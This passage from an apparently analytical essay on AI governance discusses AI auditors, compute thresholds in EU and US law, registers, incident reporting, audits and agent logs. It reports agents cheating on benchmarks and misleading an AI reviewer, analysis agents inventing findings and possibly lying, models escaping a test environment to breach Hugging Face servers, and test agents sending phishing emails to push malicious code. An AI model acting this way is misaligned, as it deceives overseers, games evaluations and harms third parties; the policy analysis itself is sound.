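The agents' best methods beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed ideas. This took the agents 6.4 hours on average. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the researchers couldn't refine their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents also cost much less than researchers. Each costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five can work for 48 hours for under $1,000, not counting the chips used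 for training.

How much this helps depends on how much of each review people still have to do. If they have to do a tenth of the work, the same staff can complete at most ten times as many reviews, however cheap computing becomes. Growth in the number of systems also erodes a one-time tenfold gain. In the invented example at the start of the section, the reviewed share shrinks by 35% a year, which would cancel the gain in a little over five years.

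But automated inspection can keep growing because it runs on the same chips as the systems it inspects. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing faster than the number of public models. If inspectors got a steady share of that capacity, they could run standard tests on a growing proportion of those models. This seriously weakens step four for faults that existing tests can measure.

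It helps much less with faults that nobody has thought to test for. Chen and colleagues' agents needed a benchmark to optimise for, and when they optimised for only one, the improvement didn't generalise. Some faults may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each test for them would take days.

### Who checks the auditor?

An AI auditor is also an opaque system, and the early evidence on such auditors is mixed. METR's analysis agents left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model doing the analysis, was also involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

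Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In 10, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8, it tried to mislead the AI reviewer about its plan. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the 39 became a method that the researchers reported. But the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that confirmed the cases, so the true rate could be higher if the model misses its own cheating.

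A second AI auditor helps only if it catches faulty systems that the first one misses. If two auditors each miss a tenth of the faulty systems and their mistakes are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. Two copies of one model probably miss most of the same systems, so the second copy would add little.

Inspectors can measure an auditor's reliability without understanding how it works. They can plant known faults and count how many it finds, or recheck a random sample of its reports. If people check 300 random reports and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all reports are wrong, whether the auditor wrote ten thousand or a million. The human work therefore doesn't have to grow with the number of systems, although 1% of a million could still mean 10,000 wrong reports. The method also requires people to recognise errors. METR's investigators tried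 to check their agents' work by hand and found it difficult because both the transcripts and the agents' analysis were often hard to interpret.

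## Should rules for AI depend on computing power?

Governments have too few inspectors to review every AI system thoroughly, so they have to choose which ones to look at first. Under most laws about the largest models, that choice depends on training compute.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, explains why compute attracts regulators. Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can keep chips away from somebody, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. It is quantifiable, because anyone with access to the records can count the chips and the hours they ran. And only a few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so a government can control the supply by regulating those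 companies.

These properties support controls on chips better than they support a legal threshold. A threshold mainly needs compute to be quantifiable, and an outsider can't count the chips in a training run that the developer keeps secret. Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend thresholds only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. They would base the required precautions on the results of that examination. Compute roughly indicates what a model may be able to do, and a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when the model can't yet be tested.

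### The thresholds now in force

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The provider may argue that the model is an exception and does not pose a systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the provider takes on extra duties and can ask for a reassessment after six months.

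The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts this with American bills, which set higher thresholds. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The Commission's guidelines use a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help determine whether a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, counts as general-purpose. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, as Mondaq explains.

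California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to the California Department of Technology, the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A developer of such a model is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

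According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

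California can't change its threshold as easily as the Commission can. The California Assembly (2025) records that legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. They instead told the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Legislators also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.

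New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and, after amendments, the same revenue test. Illinois passed a related law in July 2026 that also requires yearly third-party audits.

The figure of 10²⁶ operations came from the federal government, which no longer uses it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above that size, and CSIS traces the high American thresholds to the order. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had issued an export rule covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which the Trump administration withdrew in May.

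### Models that developers never release

A model can be dangerous before its developer offers it to anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

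The AI Act is poorly suited to prototypes. In Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), the legal commentator Zhang Ying points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. Zhang therefore sees real room for dispute over whether duties such as adversarial testing and incident reporting apply to a model still under evaluation, even though the Commission can designate models on its own initiative.

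The American state laws apply earlier in a model's development. California's law covers a developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model, and the Illinois law explicitly covers development itself. But Zhang notes that the main disclosure duties in both states begin when the developer deploys a model. The states oversee earlier stages indirectly, California through its summaries of internal risks and Illinois through its audits.

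OpenAI itself asked California in August 2026 to require monitoring during training and evaluation, according to Diario TI. Lowering a computing threshold wouldn't achieve this. If the duties begin only at release, a regulator could set the threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP and still learn nothing about a model before then.

### What growth does to a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold covers more models every year, as the forecasts of very large models showed. The law firm Orrick, in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), calls this scope creep and expects the yearly review to deal with it. The cost of reaching the threshold also falls. If compute per dollar keeps growing 1.49 times a year, a training run that costs $30 million today will cost $3 million in just under six years, and a law written for a handful of rich companies would then cover many ordinary ones.

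Dangerous models can also fall below the threshold, because better training methods achieve the same result with less compute. In the image-classification example, the required compute halved every nine months. If language models improved at that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ in two and a half years.

Whether growth makes a fixed threshold too low or too high depends on the law's purpose. Legislators have to raise the threshold to keep covering only the few most advanced models, but lower it to keep covering every model with a particular dangerous ability. California's law covers frontier models, but its purpose is to address catastrophic harm, and the two will eventually require different thresholds. The legislators seem to have anticipated this. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law's text, includes a finding that models from smaller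 companies or behind the frontier may come to pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

Some compute isn't counted, such as the extra computation that reasoning models do while answering. But reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, happens during training, and California explicitly includes it in the total.

Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, is harder to deal with. Suppose a large model with a trillion active weights writes a billion tokens of worked answers. Generating text takes about two operations per weight for each token, so this takes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training an existing small model with 10 billion weights on those answers takes another 6 × 10¹⁹. The total is nearly 50,000 times smaller than California's threshold. The small model won't match the large one at everything, but it may acquire a particular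 skill that originally took far more compute to develop.

New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it first passed, in June 2025. That version covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. The compute for the small model in this example would cost far less.

### Anthropic's models below 10²⁶

The clearest evidence against the American threshold came on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some much less. ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that the models below that level included some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

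That is far below the trend in training compute. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, and growth of 5 times a year would bring that to 2.5 × 10²⁷ by March 2026. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than a twenty-fifth of that amount. According to Willison, when Anthropic corrected the writer about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025, it added that future models would be much bigger. Some may have been, but most of those released in 2026 were still below 10²⁶ FLOP.

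The statement comes from the company and gives no figures for individual models, so outsiders can't check it. It also doesn't cover other developers, whose models may be much larger, as xAI's Grok 4 was. But one leading developer whose models mostly fall below the threshold is enough to show that a model can have frontier abilities without being a "frontier model" under California law.

The law could still cover Anthropic. A single model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would make it a frontier developer, and it easily passes the revenue test. It would then have to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, but the law would not require a transparency report for each capable model below the computing threshold.

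The size of one training run is also a poor guide to a company's total use of compute. A B200 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 31 million hours to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. At an assumed rent of $4 an hour, the run would cost around $120 million, or little more than 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The rest pays for things such as experiments, failed runs, reinforcement-learning research and serving customers.

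McCandlish also blamed the compute threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. This claim is less convincing, because the incident involved OpenAI's models and he acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know how much compute other developers use. Another possible explanation is that California's definition of a reportable incident covers loss of control that leads to death or injury, but doesn't clearly cover agents that break into another company's servers without hurting anyone. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies in September how to extend reporting to such cases.

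Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) had already proposed a lower threshold. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The framework adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

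Lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only two and a half years of progress at the pace assumed earlier. The company test creates another gap, because a small developer could train a dangerous model above 10²⁵ FLOP and remain exempt.

The proposal drew criticism from opposite directions. Fortune reported in August 2026 that the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. A common related complaint is that large companies support regulation because it burdens their smaller competitors more. Amodei replied that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, often by exempting companies with low revenue or training costs.

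McCandlish's reply is right about the thresholds. A company with $50 million in revenue and the same amount in research spending would have no duties under Anthropic's proposal, however large its model. He also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. But a large company could still find the rules easier to meet than a competitor that has just outgrown the exemption.

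The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173* (2026), thought the proposal required too little, calling it "not ambitious obligations, but sure". Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for its limited scope but also says the definition of a frontier model could be improved.

OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, published about a week before Anthropic's, left this question largely open. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the blueprint gives much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to define or measure the thresholds. A federal law could therefore remove the states' thresholds before anyone had agreed on a replacement.

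### Four kinds of trigger

California's Department of Technology has to consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training if a definition covers them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are useful tests for any definition, but a definition could pass all of them and still cover the wrong models.

| Trigger | Can a developer tell before training? | Can outsiders check? | Main weakness |
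|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute: more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Only if the developer discloses its compute | Covers more and more ordinary models and misses efficient ones |
| Frontier-relative: more than a tenth of the largest run | Only if someone publishes the largest run | Only with figures from several developers | Drops dangerous models once the frontier moves on |
| Developer-based: more than $1 billion in yearly research spending | Usually | Yes, if auditors check the accounts | Misses small developers with capable models |
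| Capability-based: passes a test of dangerous abilities | No | Yes, with enough access to the model | Needs good tests and scarce inspectors |

A frontier-relative threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable, at around 15 new ones a year in Kumar and Manning's forecast. But a model doesn't become less dangerous because the largest training runs have grown. The largest known run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would start at 5 × 10²⁵. If the largest run grows fivefold each year, the threshold would reach 1.25 × 10²⁷ after two years. If the compute needed for a given ability also halves every nine months, a developer could by then use only 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about one-eightieth of the threshold, to train a model with an ability that first took 10²⁶. This would matter less if society had learned to defend itself against that ability by then.

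A trigger based on the developer's size suits companies that improve models continuously, because it applies to everything they do, including research on models they never release. It also avoids arguments over which experiments belong to which training run. Revenue alone is a poor measure of size because a new company can raise billions of dollars before it sells anything, so Anthropic's alternative test of research spending is a sensible addition. But once a company releases a model's weights, a small firm can modify the model for very little money, and the trigger won't cover that firm.

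A trigger based on a model's capabilities is the one most closely tied to what the rules are meant to prevent, but it is also the hardest to apply. As with inspection, tests become less useful over time, and some models can deliberately underperform on them. A developer that has to comply only if its model does well on a test may also have little interest in finding out how well the model can do.

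In June 2026 the US government restricted AI models without using a compute threshold. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its most advanced models. According to Mowshowitz, the administration acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. He writes that the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to fix insecure code, and that other models could find the same weaknesses. Without agreed tests, officials can act quickly on a model's abilities, but developers can't know beforehand what will count as too dangerous.

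Combining triggers avoids some of these problems. The California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, the text of a proposed ballot measure, lists tests of valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue, compute and number of employees, and adds a separate requirement about capabilities. A simpler combination would use compute or research spending to decide who must test their models, and the test results to decide the stricter duties. Heim and Koessler recommend a similar approach, but this one would also require a company with large research spending to test its efficiently trained models.

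### Limits on growth itself

A threshold determines which models a rule applies to, while a cap limits how much compute developers can use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI researchers, proposes prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about three times the compute used to train GPT-3 and an eighth of what Alibaba used for Qwen2.5-72B, so the cap would rule out training runs as large as those behind some models that anyone can already download.

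Enforcing such a cap depends on the physical properties of compute that Sastry and colleagues describe. Inspectors would have to find the large clusters of chips and check what their owners do with them. Efficiency gains would still weaken the cap. At the same pace, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁴ FLOP in five years. The MIRI proposal therefore also restricts some AI research, which is much harder to detect than a data centre.

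Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that the industry accept a common speed limit based on loss instead of computing power. Loss is a language model's average error during pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Lower loss usually means a better base model. The limit was meant to guard against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without adequate human oversight.

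Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December 2026 with figures that ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reproduces. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

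The loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the score rose by 22 points, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach an agent to maximize its reward by any means available.

These are only four models, but they are enough to show that limiting pre-training loss alone is a poor way to control the pace of AI progress. Such a limit could still have some effect, because a better base model may make later reinforcement learning more productive. Kaplan would track benchmark scores after all training, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research, and would consider these measures together. He would also place outside auditors inside companies and delay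 the internal use of a new model to build its successor.

California may regulate that last use directly. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) recommended giving the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. This figure could reveal changes that the size of individual training runs doesn't, such as a company assigning thousands of agents to improve its algorithms. Disclosure would require defining automated research, though, since programmers now use AI for much of their ordinary work. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom has drafted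 legislation on outside oversight and emergency shutdowns and wants it passed before he leaves office.

Amodei has asked for slower development across the industry. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026) reports that in a later essay he called for the US government to require pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of models, along with independent safety audits. Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next flagship model by six weeks, to January 2027. For 14 days after training a new model, it also won't use that model to speed up further development.

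Pauses of 60 to 90 days would slow progress without stopping it. Suppose a developer releases a new generation every six months and each one scores 7 points higher on Epoch's index, which matches the recent pace of 14 points a year. Adding a pause to each cycle would lengthen it to eight or nine months and reduce the pace to between 9 and 10.5 points a year. The pace would fall less if researchers used the pause to improve their methods.

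Chip makers would also keep producing chips during the pause. If the world's AI compute keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, it will increase by 17% to 27% in 60 to 90 days, and developers could use the extra compute for a larger next run. Regulators would get more time to examine the existing generation but might face a bigger jump to the next one. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how regulators use that time.

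Jefferson Public Radio reports that Trump has called the appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy" and wants faster development because of competition from China. But his administration accepts some oversight. In June it asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, and the export controls on Anthropic's models interrupted their deployment more abruptly than a scheduled pause would have.

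The argument about China has some force if only American companies pause. Several of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and open-weight models as a group trail the best closed ones by about four months. A single pause of 60 to 90 days would use up half to three-quarters of that lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. They might slow down, though, because developers that train on the outputs of leading models would have less to learn from without new releases. The argument is weaker if both countries pause, but each would then need a way to verify that the other had stopped. Satellite images and electricity use may reveal a large data centre, but they don't show whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

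## What can regulators require when systems are numerous and opaque?

Compute thresholds and caps apply to the largest models. A program that screens job applicants may need only a millionth as much compute to train, so regulators need other rules for it. Most of these rules require someone to register a system, publish facts about it, report its failures, hire an auditor or explain its decisions.

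The amount of work a regulatory duty creates depends on what it applies to. Suppose 1,000 systems run on ten models. A duty to describe each model requires ten documents, while a duty to register each system requires 1,000 entries. If companies build another 9,000 systems on the same models, the register grows to 10,000 entries, but the number of documents stays at ten.

### Registers

A register counts AI systems, so regulators can use it to test the second step of the argument, that these systems multiply quickly. Inspectors can also use it to choose which systems to examine, but it doesn't make any system easier to understand.

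The EU's AI Act requires companies to register high-risk systems in a central database before putting them into use. A system counts as high-risk mainly because of its purpose, not its training compute. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit checks, the pricing of life and health insurance, education and law enforcement among the areas covered.

The provider, usually the company that developed the system, may decide that an exception applies, for example because the system only does a narrow clerical task. It must then document its reasons and still register the system, but with less information. The Commission proposed abolishing this registration requirement in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, as the law firm Cooley explains. The final package kept the requirement, according to Mondaq's *Council Of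 The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*.

Keeping the register entry matters because providers judge for themselves whether the exception applies. If they claimed it for 5,000 systems and were wrong about one in twenty, 250 high-risk systems would escape the rules. An authority can pick 200 entries at random from the register, ask for the providers' reasons, and expect to find about ten mistakes. It wouldn't know which companies to ask if the entries weren't required.

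It is unclear whether companies have to register yet. The Omnibus postponed the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. According to an article quoted by BHRRC, which tracks companies' human-rights records, registration seems to have moved to late 2027 too. But the amendments did not change a separate provision on the duty to register, which could mean that companies had to register by August 2026. Until this is settled, the number of registered systems will depend more on how companies interpret the law than on how many high-risk systems exist.

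According to Legal 500, the Act covers a high-risk system launched before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely if the company never significantly redesigns it.

China has run registers for longer. Since 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could shape public opinion have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services with similar influence have also had to pass a security assessment. By the end of 2024, the agency had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year. The total grew nearly fivefold in 2024, partly because existing services were filing under a new rule. The count also depends on how fast officials approve services.

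Chinese companies that build an app on a model already on file go through a simpler local registration, and they had registered 105 apps this way by the end of 2024. This saves officials from reviewing the same model again for every app.

### Disclosure

Disclosure duties address only the part of the third step that comes from secrecy. Providers of general-purpose models in the EU must document certain information for regulators and the companies that build on their models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training. Open-source developers whose models pose no systemic risk are exempt from the documentation but must still publish the summary.

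In its template for the summary, the Commission asks providers that collected text from the web to name the internet domains that supplied the most content. A newspaper can check whether its site is on the list, but it won't learn why the model gave a particular answer, because the list doesn't explain how training changed the model's weights.

The work of documenting AI models grows with the number of models. One set of documents serves every company that builds on the same model. Most models derived from it don't need their own documents, although fine-tuning can leave the originals out of date.

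Each high-risk system needs its own documentation, so compliance costs grow with the number of systems. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in added compliance costs per system for certain high-risk systems. If that second-hand figure is right, companies would pay about €24 million to €40 million more for 1,000 such systems, and ten times as much for 10,000.

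The AI Office first used its enforcement powers in August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to model providers. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests had gone out that week, and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, also described them as already sent. Mondaq's date of 29 August must therefore be wrong.

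The right date for the AI Office's first requests for information is almost certainly 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives that date, as does Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The wrong date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates her post to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

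In some requests, the AI Office asked developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

The office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these companies had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions. A missing summary isn't always a breach, because providers have until August 2027 to publish one for models that were on the market before August 2025.

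If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not answering. The Commission can also evaluate the company's model, demand changes to it or restrict its availability in the EU. Sending 30 letters is easy, but checking the answers takes experts, and the AI Office has too few. The signatories of an open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

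### Incident reporting

Incident reports reduce the inspection work in step four by showing inspectors which systems have already failed. If the number of systems grows tenfold and each fails as often as before, the number of reports also grows tenfold. But many of those reports may concern the same model, and correcting it once can help everyone who uses it.

Under the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Providers can show they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which sets deadlines for a first report. The deadlines include two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

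*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI notified the AI Office. But according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. Both accounts could be true if the AI Office received the notification after the post was published.

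*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents at all. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, if an escaped model attacked only a hospital in Australia, its developer might not have to tell the AI Office, although the model would be just as dangerous.

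The Commission may soon test its interpretation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, though these could slip to January. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research.

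Officially, the Commission has only asked for information. According to Uuk, it wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed. It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

Tests run by outside evaluators can go wrong too. In July 2026, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs while UK AISI was testing their hacking abilities. Wright reports that Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, the agent invented identities and sent phishing emails to persuade a developer to approve malicious code for a real software project.

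The institute spotted the activity in traffic leaving its network, contained it within about an hour and published a report. But a law that requires only providers to report would not have covered the institute, which was the evaluator.

Reporting also depends on someone noticing a fault and being willing to report it. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes new channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models. When more people use a model, more can spot its faults, but officials also have more complaints to sort through.

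### Independent audits

An audit can check a developer's claims, which helps overcome secrecy and gives inspectors better evidence. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly third-party audits of frontier developers. Five developers would need five audits a year, no matter how many systems run on their models. Each audit takes longer as a company releases more models, but an auditor can examine the company's testing procedures and then check a sample of models, much as financial auditors sample transactions.

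A company-wide audit may miss a fault that appears only in one customer's use of a model. From December 2027, the EU will require some organisations to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they use it, and to send the results to a national authority. These fundamental rights impact assessments are meant to catch some such faults.

Uuk reports that the Commission is drafting a template for these assessments and plans to turn it into an automated tool. This will make each assessment cheaper, but organisations will need one for each use, and a quick form is easy to fill in carelessly. National authorities may not be ready. By March 2026, only eight EU countries had named their contact point, which was due the previous August, according to Yicai.

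Auditors also need checking, especially if the companies they audit choose and pay them. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and letting the public report misconduct to it. Such a registry could let clients learn of each other's complaints about an auditor, though it wouldn't increase the number of auditors.

The White House accord of September 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, also calls for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would be breaking its commitment without breaking the law. It also doesn't apply to developers that haven't signed it, including those in China.

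### Identifiers and activity logs for agents

AI agents pose a different problem because one company can start thousands of them in a minute. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs to show where agents are operating and what they do. Identifiers help regulators count agents, which is necessary for the second step of the argument. Monitoring and logs help inspectors keep up with what agents do without understanding a model's internal workings.

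An identifier works rather like a number plate. The agent sends it with its requests, so a website's operator can see that they come from an AI and look up who is responsible. If an agent places 500 fraudulent orders, the shop can block that agent and contact whoever runs it. Software issues and checks identifiers, so handling a million takes little more human time than handling a thousand. Identifiers need a cryptographic signature because anyone could copy a plain number.

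Current European rules help people recognise AI, but they don't let a website identify which agent placed an order. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to an AI, and AI-generated content has had to carry machine-readable marks, though older systems have until December to add them.

A log records what an agent received and what it did, and keeping one costs little. All the world's models process about 5 billion tokens a second. At roughly four bytes per token, a year of that text would fill about 630,000 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, the disks would cost about $13 million, while companies spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI data centres and chips. Backups and security would add to this, but storage would still be a small expense.

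Reading the logs is hard, as METR found in its investigation of OpenAI's agents, but simple checks can still catch a lot. For example, UK AISI didn't have to understand Claude Mythos 5 to notice network traffic that shouldn't have been there.

The main weakness of requiring identifiers and logs is that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can leave out both. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies supplying computing power or online services could refuse agents without them. Logs also contain private conversations, so whoever stores them gains a great deal of power over users. A rule that requires logs should therefore specify who may read them and when to delete them.

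### Interpretable models for high-stakes decisions

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem in step three by not using opaque models where the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that explanations added afterwards can't be trusted. They usually come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. An imitation that always agreed with the original could replace it, but one that agrees 90% of the time gives a wrong account in one case out of ten, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

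Her best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, the secret program that scored Eric Loomis. On data from Broward County in Florida, she reports, a short list of rules was about as accurate. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if any of the following is true:

- he is a man aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences
- the person has more than three previous offences.

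A defendant can check these rules in a minute and dispute a mistaken entry in his record. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, also found that a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending correctly 67% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. A readable model isn't necessarily a good one, since the formula was still wrong about one person in three.

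Rudin argues that simple models can often match the accuracy of opaque ones on structured data, where each column means something, such as age or income. Many different models fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. Finding it can take a lot of computation, so cheaper computing helps interpretable models as well as opaque ones. She also describes a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of known examples, and it was nearly as accurate as ordinary image networks.

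None of this evidence extends to general-purpose language models. Nobody has built an interpretable model that writes text or code as well as they do, and a word in a document doesn't have a fixed meaning the way a column for age does. But many high-stakes decisions don't require a language model to make them. A bank could use one to find an applicant's salary and length of employment in a letter, then apply a short list of rules to those facts. A person could check the facts against the letter and the decision against the rules.

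Rudin would bar opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs as well. She also suggests a milder rule requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are for the same task. More uses would mean more comparisons, but each could show that an opaque system isn't needed, and an interpretable one would be much easier to inspect later.

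### Trusting opaque systems as people trust experts

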